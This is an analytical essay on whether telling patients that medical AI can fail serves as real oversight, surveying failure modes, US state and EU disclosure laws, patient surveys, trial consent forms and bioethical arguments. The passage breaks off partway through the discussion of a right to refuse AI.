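# Does telling patients that medical AI can fail work as oversight?

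## What does it mean to disclose AI failure risk, and what would make it oversight?

Medical AI is software that uses patterns learned from large collections of data to find signs of disease in scans, estimate a patient's risks, write up consultations or answer health questions, and it makes mistakes. Hospitals, legislators and ethicists increasingly want doctors to tell patients when AI is used in their care, and some also want doctors to say that it can be wrong. One argument is that patients have a claim to know. Another is that patients who know can act as a check on the software, by turning down a poor tool or catching its errors. This would be a form of oversight, which is the ability to notice that a system is failing and to stop, correct or change it. However, the bioethicist Joshua Hatherley (2024) suggests in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine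 learning* that mandatory disclosure may help people avoid accountability when AI does harm.

Suppose a woman has a mammogram, an X-ray that screens for breast cancer, at a Texas clinic. AI software marks suspicious areas, and a radiologist interprets the images and writes the report. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence Adds Level of Scrutiny to Johns Hopkins Mammogram Reviews* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at every Johns Hopkins location. Texas law requires the clinic to tell her about the AI, and *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, from the medical liability insurer TMLT, offers sample wording. If the clinic uses that wording, it tells her that her radiologist "may use artificial intelligence (AI) software as a supportive tool", that the radiologist remains responsible for reading her images, and that the software complies with federal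 privacy rules. She also gets contact details for questions. She does not learn how often the software misses a cancer, how often it flags healthy tissue, or whether it works as well in women like her.

### Notice, risk disclosure, consent and warnings

The clinic gives this woman notice, which means telling a patient that her care involves AI without asking her permission. Risk disclosure means telling her how, how often or for whom the system fails. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes doing both. The patient first gets one sentence saying that an AI system will assist and a human stays responsible. She then gets a plain-language label that takes about 30 seconds and contains nearly everything she could use to judge the tool. It covers the tool's purpose, its main limitations and any groups in whom it may perform differently, such as patients over 75.

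Asking for consent is different because it gives the patient a decision to make. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026) sort communication about AI into three tiers by what the patient learns and what she has to do. "Disclosure" is only a written notice and calls for no decision. "Assent" means she agrees after a short explanation, much as people do before a nurse places a drip. "Informed consent" involves a discussion of risks, benefits and alternatives, as before surgery.

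A clinic can ask patients to agree to the use of AI without disclosing any risk. Huntington Health's *EBCD Patient FAQ Sheet 2025* (2025) offers women an AI-supported review of their mammogram for a fee. It promises higher accuracy and credits the programme with helping radiologists find over 500 cancers at an earlier stage. It assures women who are uneasy about AI that the software does not replace the radiologist, but it gives no figures for missed cancers or false alarms. A woman reading the sheet has more power than the patient in Texas because she can decline, but she has little more information on which to base her decision.

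A patient's signature may also concern something other than the AI's reliability. Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026) point out in their review, *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, that "consent for medical AI" can refer to the treatment itself, to whether the AI's role matters to the decision about treatment, or to the processing of personal data. TMLT's sample form for an AI note-taker asks patients to opt in, but it deals mostly with what the software does and how the vendor protects data. The closest it comes to mentioning failure is a line requiring the provider to review the transcription.

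A chatbot's warning is typically a line near the text box saying that answers may contain mistakes. The patient gets these answers directly, without a clinician, and can ignore any of them, which is more control than most hospital patients have over an AI tool. But the same warning appears with every answer, so it doesn't help her tell good answers from bad ones.

### The systems and the ways they fail

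Image readers mark or score findings in scans. Risk predictors use a patient's records to estimate the chance of an event such as a dangerous infection. Both are usually clinical decision support, meaning software that gives a clinician a finding, prediction or recommendation about a patient. Note-writing tools, often called ambient scribes, listen to a consultation and draft the record. Health chatbots are patient-facing AI because their output goes directly to the patient.

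A medical AI tool can be an improvement for patients in general and still fail a particular kind of patient. Michelle Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* illustrates this with an invented case. A hospital's software scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when it puts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at 25% or more. It predicts better than the simple calculator nurses used before. One patient, Mr Park, already has unusual vital signs because of other illnesses and recent surgery. The software sends no alert, the nurse recognises his decline late, and he dies.

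A developer can set the software to flag fainter signs so that it misses fewer findings like this one, but it will also frighten more healthy people with false alarms. Some made-up numbers show why "it can make mistakes" is not much of a risk disclosure. Suppose 1,000 women have mammograms and six of them have cancer. The software misses one cancer in ten and flags five in every hundred healthy women. It will flag about five of the six cancers and about fifty healthy women, so a flag is right only about one time in ten. A woman who had heard only that the software finds 90% of cancers would probably think a flag was right far more often.

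Scribes and chatbots fail in their own ways because they run on large language models, which generate text from patterns in a vast body of writing. Koliou and colleagues list factual errors, omissions, inconsistent framing and false reassurance, and note that the same model may answer differently when a user repeats the question. An invented sentence in a clinical note can do harm long after the visit if a later doctor relies on it.

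Medical AI can also perform worse for some groups than it does on average. Kiener (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks*, cites an example from breast cancer. Doctors tested Black women for high-risk inherited mutations less often than white women, although their risk was similar. An algorithm that depends on those test results is therefore more likely to misjudge the risk for Black patients, even if its code works as intended.

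Finally, a system that worked well at first can get worse, which engineers call drift. This can happen when the hospital's mix of patients, its scanners, or the way its staff record data changes. If the software in the example of the thousand women began to miss two cancers in ten instead of one, it would miss about six more cancers for every 10,000 women. No patient could see this from her own scan, but a hospital that tracked results for long enough might.

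### Informed consent and two ways to misjudge a machine

Informed consent is the established way for patients to control what doctors do to them, and proposals for AI disclosure rely on it heavily. *Evaluating the quality of informed consent and contemporary clinical practices*, a study of doctors in South Africa, lists the usual five elements. The doctor must provide adequate information (disclosure). The patient must be mentally able to use it (capacity), understand it (understanding), decide without coercion or deception (voluntariness), and agree (authorisation). A patient who signs a form without reading it has received some disclosure and appears to have given authorisation, but she has not understood the information.

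Disclosure concerns material information, which is whatever a reasonable patient would consider significant in deciding whether to accept care. Kiener explains that whether a risk is material depends on how bad and how likely the harm is, and on who the patient is. A concert pianist, for example, has more reason than most people to ask about slight paralysis of the hands. Kiener adds that doctors can owe patients a warning even when they don't need formal consent, such as when they prescribe a drug.

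The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as giving a single non-expert a veto over some interventions, even against the will of many expert physicians. But the veto covers only the patient's own body and treatment, and there is much medical AI she can't use it to refuse. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, contrast a chatbot that screens for depression, which a patient may choose whether to use, with a sepsis alert inside the hospital's record system, which typically neither the patient nor the clinician can opt out of. They also describe "front-door consent", where the patient accepts a bundle of terms or goes elsewhere for care, which makes it harder to call that consent voluntary.

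Even a patient with a free choice has to judge when to trust the software, and people can trust it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. A nurse who watches Mr Park less closely because no alert has sounded would be showing this bias. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the bias is especially likely with reliable systems, because it is rational to attend to other tasks when the machine is nearly always right. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice even when it outperforms the human alternative. A warning about AI errors does not help a woman if it leads her to refuse software that would have found her tumour.

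To work as oversight, a warning has to help people recognize wrong outputs, not only make them more suspicious. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong and acts once there is enough evidence. The results depend on how well the person can tell good outputs from bad ones and how readily they object. A general warning could easily change only their readiness to object. If patients query twice as many results, right and wrong alike, they will catch twice as many errors and raise twice as many needless challenges. To catch more errors without raising more needless challenges, they need a cue that points to the particular result that is wrong.

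### What a patient would need in order to oversee AI

Sterz and colleagues start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and set out four conditions a person must meet to do that. An overseer must be able to change the system or its effects (causal power). She must know enough to see the risk and what would avert it (epistemic access). She must be in command of her own actions (self-control), which rules out someone who is badly short of sleep or having a seizure. And she must want to reduce the risk (fitting intentions). Someone who can only observe lacks causal power, as does someone with only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. The contact details on the Texas form could be a real option or a pseudo-option, depending on what the clinic does with the messages.

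Gaube and colleagues define oversight more narrowly, as a deliberate activity by people with an assigned role and training for it. On that definition a patient holding a leaflet is not an overseer at all. This seems a little quick, since a person without a title can still spot a failure and get somebody to fix it. To manage that, a patient would need five things:

| Condition | What it means for a woman with an AI-read mammogram | Closest idea in published work |
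|---|---|---|
| Relevant information | She has this tool's error rates, including for women like her | Information availability (Gaube and colleagues) |
| Understanding | She grasps what those rates mean for her own result | Information interpretation (Gaube and colleagues) |
| Ability to detect a failure | She has some sign that this reading is wrong, or that the tool is getting worse | Information detection (Gaube and colleagues) |
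| Power to act | She can refuse the tool, get another reading or make a complaint that staff must answer | Causal power (Sterz and colleagues) |
| A route to correction | Her action leads someone to repair, restrict or withdraw the tool | Systemic oversight (Gaube and colleagues) |

Sterz and colleagues would group information, understanding and detection under epistemic access, but for patients it is better to separate them, because a form can give patients information without helping them understand it or detect errors. Detection is likely to be the hardest. For any AI tool, Mello asks how likely a clinician, a patient or another system is to catch an error, which depends partly on how much time there is. Someone reading a chatbot's answer at home can look it up or ring a pharmacist. Mr Park had nothing to check as his infection took hold, because the alert never came.

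The demand for a route to correction goes further than Sterz and colleagues do. They allow that influence over a system's effects can be enough. For example, someone overseeing an AI that rates university applicants might simply disregard its output and forward possible issues to the provider. A patient who opts out, refusing the AI but still receiving the care, has a similarly limited effect. She changes what happens to her, but the software reads the next woman's scan as before unless somebody collects the refusals and finds out why patients refused. Even then, the refusals might reflect algorithm aversion and be weak evidence about the tool.

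Self-control and fitting intentions are not separate conditions here. A patient nearly always wants her own scan read correctly, so her intentions are rarely the obstacle. Sedation, pain or fear can reduce her self-control, but these can be counted as limits on her ability to detect a failure or act on it.

Hardly anyone in a hospital meets all five conditions alone, and it would be unfair to expect patients to do so when radiologists aren't expected to. Gaube and colleagues divide the work among several layers of people. In their example of software that looks for bleeding in head scans, a radiologist overrides a wrong output, a safety officer reviews the pattern of errors, and a clinical lead can suspend the tool and report to the vendor. Patients have a small role too, since a hospital's compliance officer might use their reports to require that a model be retrained. The five conditions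 can therefore apply to the whole group, with the patient supplying one part. Disclosure would count as oversight if it helped her supply a part that was otherwise missing and if someone else did the rest. Gaube and colleagues fear an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

Disclosure has other purposes, which should be judged separately. Bioethics Today's *Informed Consent* cites a list of the functions of consent in research, which includes transparency, trust and agreement with a participant's values as well as the protection of welfare. Stein and colleagues surveyed members of patient advisory councils at nine hospital sites. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents gave an average score of 4.48 to the statement that all patients should be informed about AI in their care, but only 3.33 to an option to opt out. The 21 respondents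 were nearly all white and most had degrees, so the survey is weak evidence about patients in general, but it fits the researchers' view that some people value knowing about AI in their care even when they cannot refuse it.

A short notice may be all that this kind of respect requires, and the Texas form could provide it without making any scan safer. Conversely, a hospital could exercise good oversight without being very candid, by auditing its mammography software every month and fixing the problems it found but never telling patients.

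## What must patients be told now, and what are they told?

The law on telling patients about AI varies widely from place to place. Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that the United States has no comprehensive federal framework for medical AI. According to the consultancy Manatt Health, state legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 of them had become law across 22 states by the end of July. The law of informed consent is much older than these statutes, and judges developed it mainly with surgery in mind.

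### What ordinary consent law requires

American states use two main tests of what a doctor must disclose. Under the professional standard, doctors must tell patients what a reasonable doctor would tell them in the same circumstances. Under the reasonable-patient standard, they must disclose all material information. The best-known case for the reasonable-patient standard is Canterbury v. Spence, which a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided in 1972. A surgeon had not told a young man that his back operation carried about a 1% risk of paralysis, and the court held that the duty to warn should not depend on what other doctors usually say.

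Neither test clearly covers clinical decision support. The professional standard follows custom, so doctors whose colleagues never mention their software can argue that they have no duty to mention it either, though this could change as state laws make notices routine. The reasonable-patient standard seems more likely to require disclosure, because most patients tell pollsters that they want to know. But consent law mostly concerns the risks of a proposed test or treatment and the alternatives to it, and a mammogram exposes a woman to the same X-rays whether or not software reads the image afterwards. Doctors don't normally have to say which textbook they consulted or whether they asked a colleague, and a court could easily treat software the same way. If the software's advice is bad and the doctor follows it carelessly, the patient's usual remedy is a negligence claim.

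A patient who sued over lack of consent would also have to prove causation. She would generally need to show that a reasonable person who knew about the AI would have refused it, and that refusing would have prevented her injury. This would be hard to show if the software and the radiologist both missed her tumour, because the same radiologist would probably have missed it without the software. Her case would be stronger if the hospital knew that the tool did badly in women like her and had a better one available. It would also be stronger if the AI acted with little human control, because the AI would then look more like a part of her treatment, with its own risks.

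### Four state statutes

Some states have written specific duties instead of waiting for the courts. These four statutes were in force in December 2026:

| Law | What triggers the duty | What the patient must learn | Does clinician review remove the duty? | Does the law let her refuse the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | Generative AI produces a message to a patient about her health | Generative AI produced the message, and how to reach a human | Yes | No |
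| Texas SB 1188 | A practitioner uses AI for diagnosis, including recommendations on treatment | The practitioner uses this technology | No | No |
| Texas HB 149 | A provider uses AI "in relation to" care | She is interacting with an AI system | No | No |
| Rhode Island S 2570 | A provider uses AI to document a visit | AI is documenting the visit | No | No |

All four require notice but not risk disclosure, so a clinic could comply with all of them without ever telling a patient that its software makes mistakes.

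Whether a patient must be told about AI depends on which uses her state's law covers. If AI software analyzes a woman's mammogram, Texas requires that she be notified, because this is a diagnostic use. California's AB 3030 does not require notice, because the software marks her scan but does not send her a message. Rhode Island's S 2570 does not require it either, because it covers only the documentation of visits.

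*California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), archived by AGORA, specifies where the disclaimer must appear. It must be at the top of a letter or email, stay on screen throughout a chat or video, and be spoken at the start and end of a phone call. Messages about appointments and bills need no disclaimer. The instructions for reaching a human let patients contact someone if an answer looks odd, which makes this law more useful for catching errors than a general notice at registration.

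However, a clinic can leave out both the disclaimer and the instructions if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. This gives clinics a reason to check what the AI writes, and checked messages are presumably safer. But the law sets no standard for the review. If a busy doctor skims an AI-written explanation of a blood test and misses a mistake, the patient receives the explanation without the disclaimer that might have led her to question it.

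The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in effect since September 2025, requires a practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis both to review all records created with it and to tell patients about its use. The act does not specify the notice's content or require it in writing, as Mondaq's *New Texas law permits use of AI in health care* points out, so a single spoken sentence could be enough.

The other Texan statute, HB 149, has applied since January 2026, and its scope is less clear. According to the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), it covers AI "used in relation to health care service or treatment", but the provider must disclose that the consumer "is interacting with an artificial intelligence system". A patient does not interact with software that reads her scan in another room. Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA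 Requirements, Per State Laws* describes the law as applying where the patient "interacts with" AI, which would exclude much decision-support software. The broader reading, which would include such software, seems to fit the health-care clause better. The difference hardly matters for mammograms, because SB 1188 covers diagnosis anyway, but it could matter for software that schedules follow-up care. The notice must be in plain language and can be given through a link to a web page. The provider must give it by the date of the first service or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible.

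HB 149 also sets up a complaint process that is closer to oversight, although patients may never see the results. The state attorney general must run an online complaints page. A complaint of a violation allows the attorney general to demand the metrics a clinic uses to evaluate its AI, the system's known limitations and a description of how the clinic monitors it. A patient would need much the same information to judge the tool. But the statute treats a missing notice as a violation, and not a wrong scan result in itself. A clinic that gets a warning from the attorney general has 60 days to fix a violation before any lawsuit. For a missing notice, this might mean little more than writing one and changing its procedures. If the clinic does nothing, the penalty for this kind of violation is $10,000 to $12,000. Patients cannot sue under the statute.

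Rhode Island requires providers to notify patients that they use AI to document visits, and to review the documentation for accuracy afterwards. The law is 43 words long (Data Protection Report, *Rhode Island's new AI and healthcare privacy law*, 2026) and took effect on 22 June 2026 (Nixon Peabody, *Rhode Island joins states regulating AI in healthcare*, 2026). A statement from the Rhode Island Legislature gives protecting patients as one reason for disclosing the use of AI scribes. The review seems likely to protect patients more than the notice does, because it is aimed directly at errors in the record. The notice might help if it led patients to read their own notes, since they were in the room and could recognise a recorded symptom that they never mentioned.

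### Refusing the AI, and laws that go beyond notice

None of these four statutes gives patients an opt-out. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) explains that the Texas notice lets patients make informed decisions, "such as whether to seek care from a different provider". That option is realistic for someone booking a routine scan in a large city, but it is little use to a patient already in a hospital bed or one whose only local clinic uses the software. Changing providers also means giving up the doctor along with the AI.

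Patients have more power where the law requires consent. Another Rhode Island law of 2026, also described by Nixon Peabody, requires written consent when a therapist uses AI in recorded sessions. It also forbids licensed professionals from using AI for independent therapeutic decisions or treatment plans. For ordinary consultations, according to JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, few states specifically require doctors to disclose AI scribes, but existing laws on recording conversations still apply. Some states require everyone in a conversation to agree before anyone records it, so a patient there can refuse the scribe even without a law on AI.

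Other states' rules apply in different situations. According to Mondaq, Utah requires people in regulated occupations, including doctors, to disclose prominently that they are using AI in their services. JUCM lists Maine and Arizona as states with rules for areas such as behavioural health. PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules* (2026) reports that Louisiana has joined Rhode Island and California in setting requirements for AI scribes.

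Several state legislatures have gone beyond disclosure and banned AI therapy chatbots. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. A ban does not depend on a distressed person reading a warning and acting on it, but it also takes the chatbot away from anyone it might have helped.

California's newest laws do deal with failure risk, but they send the information to hospitals. From 1 January 2027, Senate Bill 503 will require developers of clinical decision support to give hospitals and clinics a statement of the system's intended uses and its known or reasonably foreseeable risks. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* lists the documentation that must go with it:

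- summaries of the training data, including how well it represents different groups where developers have that information
- how the developer evaluated the system's performance and limitations
- any known or foreseeable risk of biased effects, and what the developer has done about them
- advice on how to use and monitor the system.

The firm expects hospitals to welcome this information, because developers have generally been unwilling to provide it. So a clinic that wanted to give patients a serious risk disclosure may often have lacked the facts to write one. SB 503 should make that easier, although the firm's summary includes no duty to share the information with patients.

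A companion law, Assembly Bill 1979, relies on the clinician. The bill history in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) shows that earlier drafts would have barred clinical decisions based solely on the software's output. The final version requires hospitals to take reasonable steps so that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". It also forbids them to let AI independently perform clinical functions that the law reserves for licensed people. The official summary mentions no new notice for patients.

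Lawmakers may be silent about error rates because nobody has settled what rate is acceptable. Tanner reports that Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, asked at a conference whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy is good enough for a sepsis algorithm, and answered that "we don't know". But a hospital could tell patients how accurate a tool is, or at least which groups it works less well for, before anyone agrees on a threshold.

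### The European Union and Italy

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates several duties toward people affected by AI, which take effect on different dates. Article 50 has applied since August 2026. It requires companies that supply AI systems for direct interaction with people, such as health chatbots, to ensure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Someone using a symptom checker should therefore be told that it is AI, but Article 50 does not entitle her to learn how often the checker's advice is wrong.

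Under a broader duty in Article 26, organisations that use "high-risk" AI to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people that they are subject to the system. This duty covers only the uses listed in one annex of the Act, including systems that triage emergency patients and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health services. Most image readers and risk predictors are high-risk because they are medical devices that need an outside safety assessment, and that status alone does not trigger the duty. The same limit applies to Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that harm them. The Act may therefore give a woman the right to know that AI helped to rank her in an emergency department queue, but not that AI read her mammogram.

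Lawmakers have also postponed the high-risk rules, which now start in December 2027 for the listed uses. For AI in medical devices, they start in August 2028 (Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*). Device makers will then have to give hospitals instructions that cover the system's accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, performance in particular groups. Like California's SB 503, this gives the important information to the hospital.

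EU data protection law already gives people rights over significant decisions that a computer makes entirely on its own, but these rights rarely help when a doctor makes the final decision.

Italy goes further than the AI Act in requiring that patients be told about AI. Article 7 of its Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, gives patients a right to be informed about the use of AI in their care. The right is not limited to chatbots or scribes, and it still applies when a doctor reviews the AI's output. Article 7 also leaves every medical decision to the doctor. It requires health AI to be reliable and to be periodically checked and updated to keep errors to a minimum, but it does not require anyone to tell patients about errors or create a separate right to refuse the AI. An older law on consent, Law 219/2017, entitles patients to hear the risks of a proposed test or treatment and to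 refuse it. As in America, it is unclear whether software that reads a test counts as part of the test.

### What patients say they know

Most Americans want more than most of these laws provide. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports on a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 people, designed to represent all US adults. In the survey, 72% said it was extremely or very important for a provider to tell them about using AI in their care, and 7% said it was not too important or not at all important.

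Support for notice was strongest where AI can affect a medical decision. 81% wanted to be told when AI is used for scans and diagnosis, and 80% for explanations of lab results, compared with 72% for note-taking, 64% for prescription refills and 56% for scheduling. Rhode Island's S 2570 requires notice for a task where fewer people wanted it, but not for scans. California's exemption for reviewed messages also looks out of line with public opinion, since a patient may well want to know that AI wrote the explanation of her results even if a doctor has read it. However, the survey did not cover that case, and a doctor's review might satisfy some respondents.

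Only 16% of respondents said that providers had used medical AI in their care, while 37% said providers had not and 46% were not sure. Among those who said yes, just 22% felt that they understood extremely or very well how it had been used. People with postgraduate degrees were about as likely to be unsure whether AI had been used (48%) as those who had not gone beyond high school (46%).

More than half of respondents (53%) also said they had little or no say over whether a provider used AI, while 33% felt they had at least some. While 63% wanted more say, 21% were comfortable with what they had. White adults were more likely than Black, Hispanic or Asian adults to report little or no say (60%, compared with 40% to 43%). This gap may reflect different expectations as much as different treatment, because the survey measured what people believed about their care.

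Doctors report far more use of AI than patients do. In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, the largest professional body for US doctors, 66% of doctors said they used AI in their work, up from 38% a year earlier, and the share has probably grown since. This survey and Pew's measure different things, so the gap between 66% and Pew's 16% doesn't show that doctors are hiding AI from most of their patients. A doctor who uses AI only to summarise research papers counts as a user, even though no patient would say that AI had been part of her care.

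The surveys also count different people. Suppose that 66 of every 100 doctors use AI, each with one patient in ten, and that every doctor has the same number of patients. Then doctors use AI with fewer than 7% of patients. The share of doctors who say they use AI can also understate how many patients it affects, because a sepsis alert can scan every patient on a ward without any doctor thinking of it as "using AI". And patients can report only what they noticed or were told. The 46% who did not know are therefore better evidence about disclosure than the gap between the surveys, because they show how often patients lack the first fact they would need to question an AI tool.

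### What consent forms contain

Clinical trials are a good place to look for proper risk disclosure, because research ethics rules generally require investigators to tell participants about foreseeable risks. In *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials*, Su, Xiao and colleagues (2026) searched ClinicalTrials.gov in June 2025 and found 114 trials involving AI that had public consent forms. The trials covered 32 clinical fields, most often cancer and heart disease.

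In 66 of the 114 forms (58%), participants could not learn what type of AI the trial involved or what it was for. The public registry entries lacked this information for only 34 trials (30%), so investigators often disclosed more about the AI in the registry than to the people they were recruiting.

Risks got even less attention. Twenty-one forms (18.4%) mentioned no risks at all, and another 42 (36.8%) stated that there were no additional risks. Privacy was the most commonly mentioned risk (22.8% of forms), while 18.4% mentioned clinical or physical harm. Only three forms (2.6%) described operational or technical risks, the category closest to a warning that the AI itself might fail. The true share that warned of AI failure could be somewhat higher, because the researchers did not count AI-specific risks separately and may have classed a mention of wrong diagnosis as clinical harm.

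Some of the statements about "no additional risks" may also have been accurate. Su and colleagues rated 62 of the trials as low risk, and AI that only processes data after a participant has gone home can't do much to her. What is harder to excuse is that forms for riskier trials were no easier to read. The researchers measured difficulty with the SMOG index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs from the number of words with three or more syllables:

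SMOG = 1.043 × √(long words × 30 ÷ sentences) + 3.13

They set the limit at a reading level of 13, roughly the start of college. A form reaches that level with about three long words per sentence, which is easy when it has to discuss "artificial intelligence" and "confidentiality". Only 16 forms (14%) were below this limit and short enough to read in about ten minutes. Thirteen had a visual aid, and only one of these aids explained what the AI did.

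Su and colleagues acknowledge that investigators may have changed the forms before using them or added explanations in conversation. They could also study only trials that made their forms public. Even so, it is discouraging that the risk of failure appeared so rarely in documents meant to describe risks. Ordinary clinics, which face weaker rules, seem unlikely to do better.

### How hospitals and clinics tell patients

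There is much less evidence about routine care. Hospital leaders still disagree about whether to tell patients about AI at all. *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* (Bruce, 2026) reports a debate between the chief health information officer of the hospital group Mass General Brigham, the head of the company K Health and a cardiologist at the federal research agency ARPA-H.

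The templates that advisers circulate give some idea of what patients are likely to see. TMLT passes on a list from the Medical Group Management Association, a trade body for medical practices. According to the list, a good disclosure describes the tools, explains how the practice uses them while emphasising that providers review the outputs, explains how data is handled, and offers a way to ask questions. The list does not include errors, so a practice that followed it carefully would reassure patients that a human checks the AI without mentioning what the human is checking for.

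The least informative approach is a general form covering every tool. TMLT reproduces sample wording in which a practice tells patients that it uses "certain artificial intelligence (AI) tools" and asks them to consent to these as part of their treatment. Patients are likely to get this form with the other papers they sign at registration. A notice on a hospital's website or patient portal, the online account where people read results and messages, requires even less of them, and under HB 149 a Texas clinic may simply link to one. These methods are cheap and can cover software that runs in the background on thousands of records. But they come long before any particular AI output, so a patient has little reason to remember them when a worrying result arrives.

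Patients are more likely to be asked individually about note-taking tools, partly because these tools record their voices. Patients who opt in under TMLT's template for scribes must renew their consent every year. Doctors can also ask aloud at the start of a visit, which takes a few seconds and lets the patient ask a question or say no. A patient who refuses loses very little, since the doctor can type the notes instead. Patients therefore tend to have much more control over a tool that writes up their visit than over one that reads their scan or determines whether a nurse gets an alert.

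## Why might doctors owe patients this information, and do the arguments hold?

A doctor can owe a patient information that no statute requires. Hatherley examines four arguments for a moral duty to tell patients about medical AI, which appeal to risk, a right to refuse AI, material information and autonomy. He rejects all four and argues that doctors do nothing wrong by using clinical decision support without mentioning it. He does not claim that keeping quiet is always better, and he leaves aside robots that carry out treatment and software that keeps learning after regulators have approved it.

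### The risk of harm

The usual test for a material risk is how bad and how likely the harm is. Kiener applies this test to "black box" AI, systems whose reasoning in a particular case nobody can inspect, and describes three risks that he thinks doctors should sometimes disclose.

An attacker could tamper with a scan too subtly for a person to notice, so that the software labels healthy tissue as cancerous with more than 99% confidence. Software can also learn bias from doctors. Older women with heart attacks often have unusual symptoms, which doctors may discount, and software trained on those doctors' records may fail to recommend the tests these women need.

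Kiener calls the remaining risk "mismatch". Researchers found that software for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as at lower risk of dying than other patients. The rating fit past outcomes because hospitals usually treated asthmatic patients aggressively, and the treatment worked. But a doctor who relied on the score to send such a patient home would withhold the treatment that had made the score low.

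Hatherley thinks some of these risks are overstated. He points out that the main threat from tampered scans is insurance fraud. Given one tampered image and one genuine one, simple detectors can pick out the tampered image more than 98% of the time. No one asks doctors to warn patients about ransomware, even though it has harmed patients by shutting down operating theatres. He seems to be right about tampering. Most of Kiener's evidence that attacks are likely concerns ordinary attacks on hospital computers, which can disrupt care with or without AI.

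Bias and mismatch are harder to dismiss. Hatherley argues that if a tool has a serious weakness, the hospital should fix it, give it a smaller role or stop using it. Asking patients to accept the weakness would shift responsibility away from the people who can do something about it. Spector-Bagdady and London similarly argue that a patient's consent does not make it acceptable to use a tool that her doctor has good reason to believe is faulty.

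However, this objection leaves out tools that are good enough to use but still fail some patients. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, argue that no diagnostic AI will be perfectly accurate in practice, and that an important ethical threshold for using one is that it does at least as well as the average doctor. Withdrawing a tool that meets this threshold could harm more patients than it protected. Surgeons similarly make an operation as safe as they can and then tell the patient about the remaining risk. Hatherley's objection gives no reason to treat AI differently from surgery if the remaining risk is large enough. But this is an argument for disclosing the risk, and the notice that most laws require would not be enough.

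Hospitals may also fail to look for the weaknesses that Hatherley wants them to fix. Donahue, in *AI, Informed Consent, and Fallacious Reasoning*, cites research finding that about 65% of US hospitals used AI-assisted predictive models and that fewer than half of those evaluated them for bias. Donahue concludes that patients should be able to opt out, and that nobody should assume they have consented just because AI has become common. But patients can't do the evaluation their hospital skipped, so the figures support making hospitals do it at least as strongly as they support Donahue's conclusion.

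Hatherley also objects that expecting doctors to disclose AI bias is a double standard, because doctors have biases about race, sex and class that affect their patients, and nobody expects them to say so before an appointment. Kiener replies that patients already know doctors can be prejudiced but tend to think machines are free from human failings, so saying nothing about AI leaves them with a false belief. He also argues that consent changes who bears the risk. A patient can blame a doctor for the doctor's own bias, but if she validly consents to AI with a known risk of bias, she gives up that complaint as long as the doctor met professional standards. She should therefore know about the risk before she consents.

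Neither reply is entirely convincing. In surveys reported in Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on medical AI, and only a third trusted health systems to use it responsibly. Someone who distrusts AI might still assume that a computer ignores her race, but Kiener would need evidence that patients assume this. His point about responsibility is awkward too, because if a patient's consent is valid only when she has heard about the bias, she keeps her right to complain when her doctor says nothing, and she might prefer to keep it.

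Ploug and Holm identify a more useful difference between doctors and software. A doctor whose patient doubts a diagnosis can reconsider it and may notice a mistake, but software that no longer learns will repeat a wrong answer whenever it receives the same data. A patient who wants an AI finding reconsidered therefore needs another person or system to do it, and she won't know this unless she knows that AI produced the finding.

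*Race in the Machine* treats bias as a question of justice. It argues that part of racial injustice might be deciding that people of colour need not know that a technology managing their health probably encodes centuries of unequal care. That would be a reason to tell them even if telling them made no diagnosis more accurate. Hatherley could still ask why doctors should disclose the technology's bias but not their own prejudices, though it isn't obvious that doctors should leave their prejudices unmentioned.

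### A right to refuse AI

Ploug and Holm have also defended a patient's right to have doctors alone diagnose her and plan her treatment. They regard this mainly as a political right. A patient might worry that a few companies will monopolise diagnosis, or that AI will come to control important institutions, and she can act on that worry by refusing AI. The worry has to be rational, meaning that she can explain consistently how society might end up in a bad state, and that her explanation fits the scientific evidence and the judgment of informed people. Since she can't refuse AI she doesn't know about, the right would require doctors to tell her when they use it.

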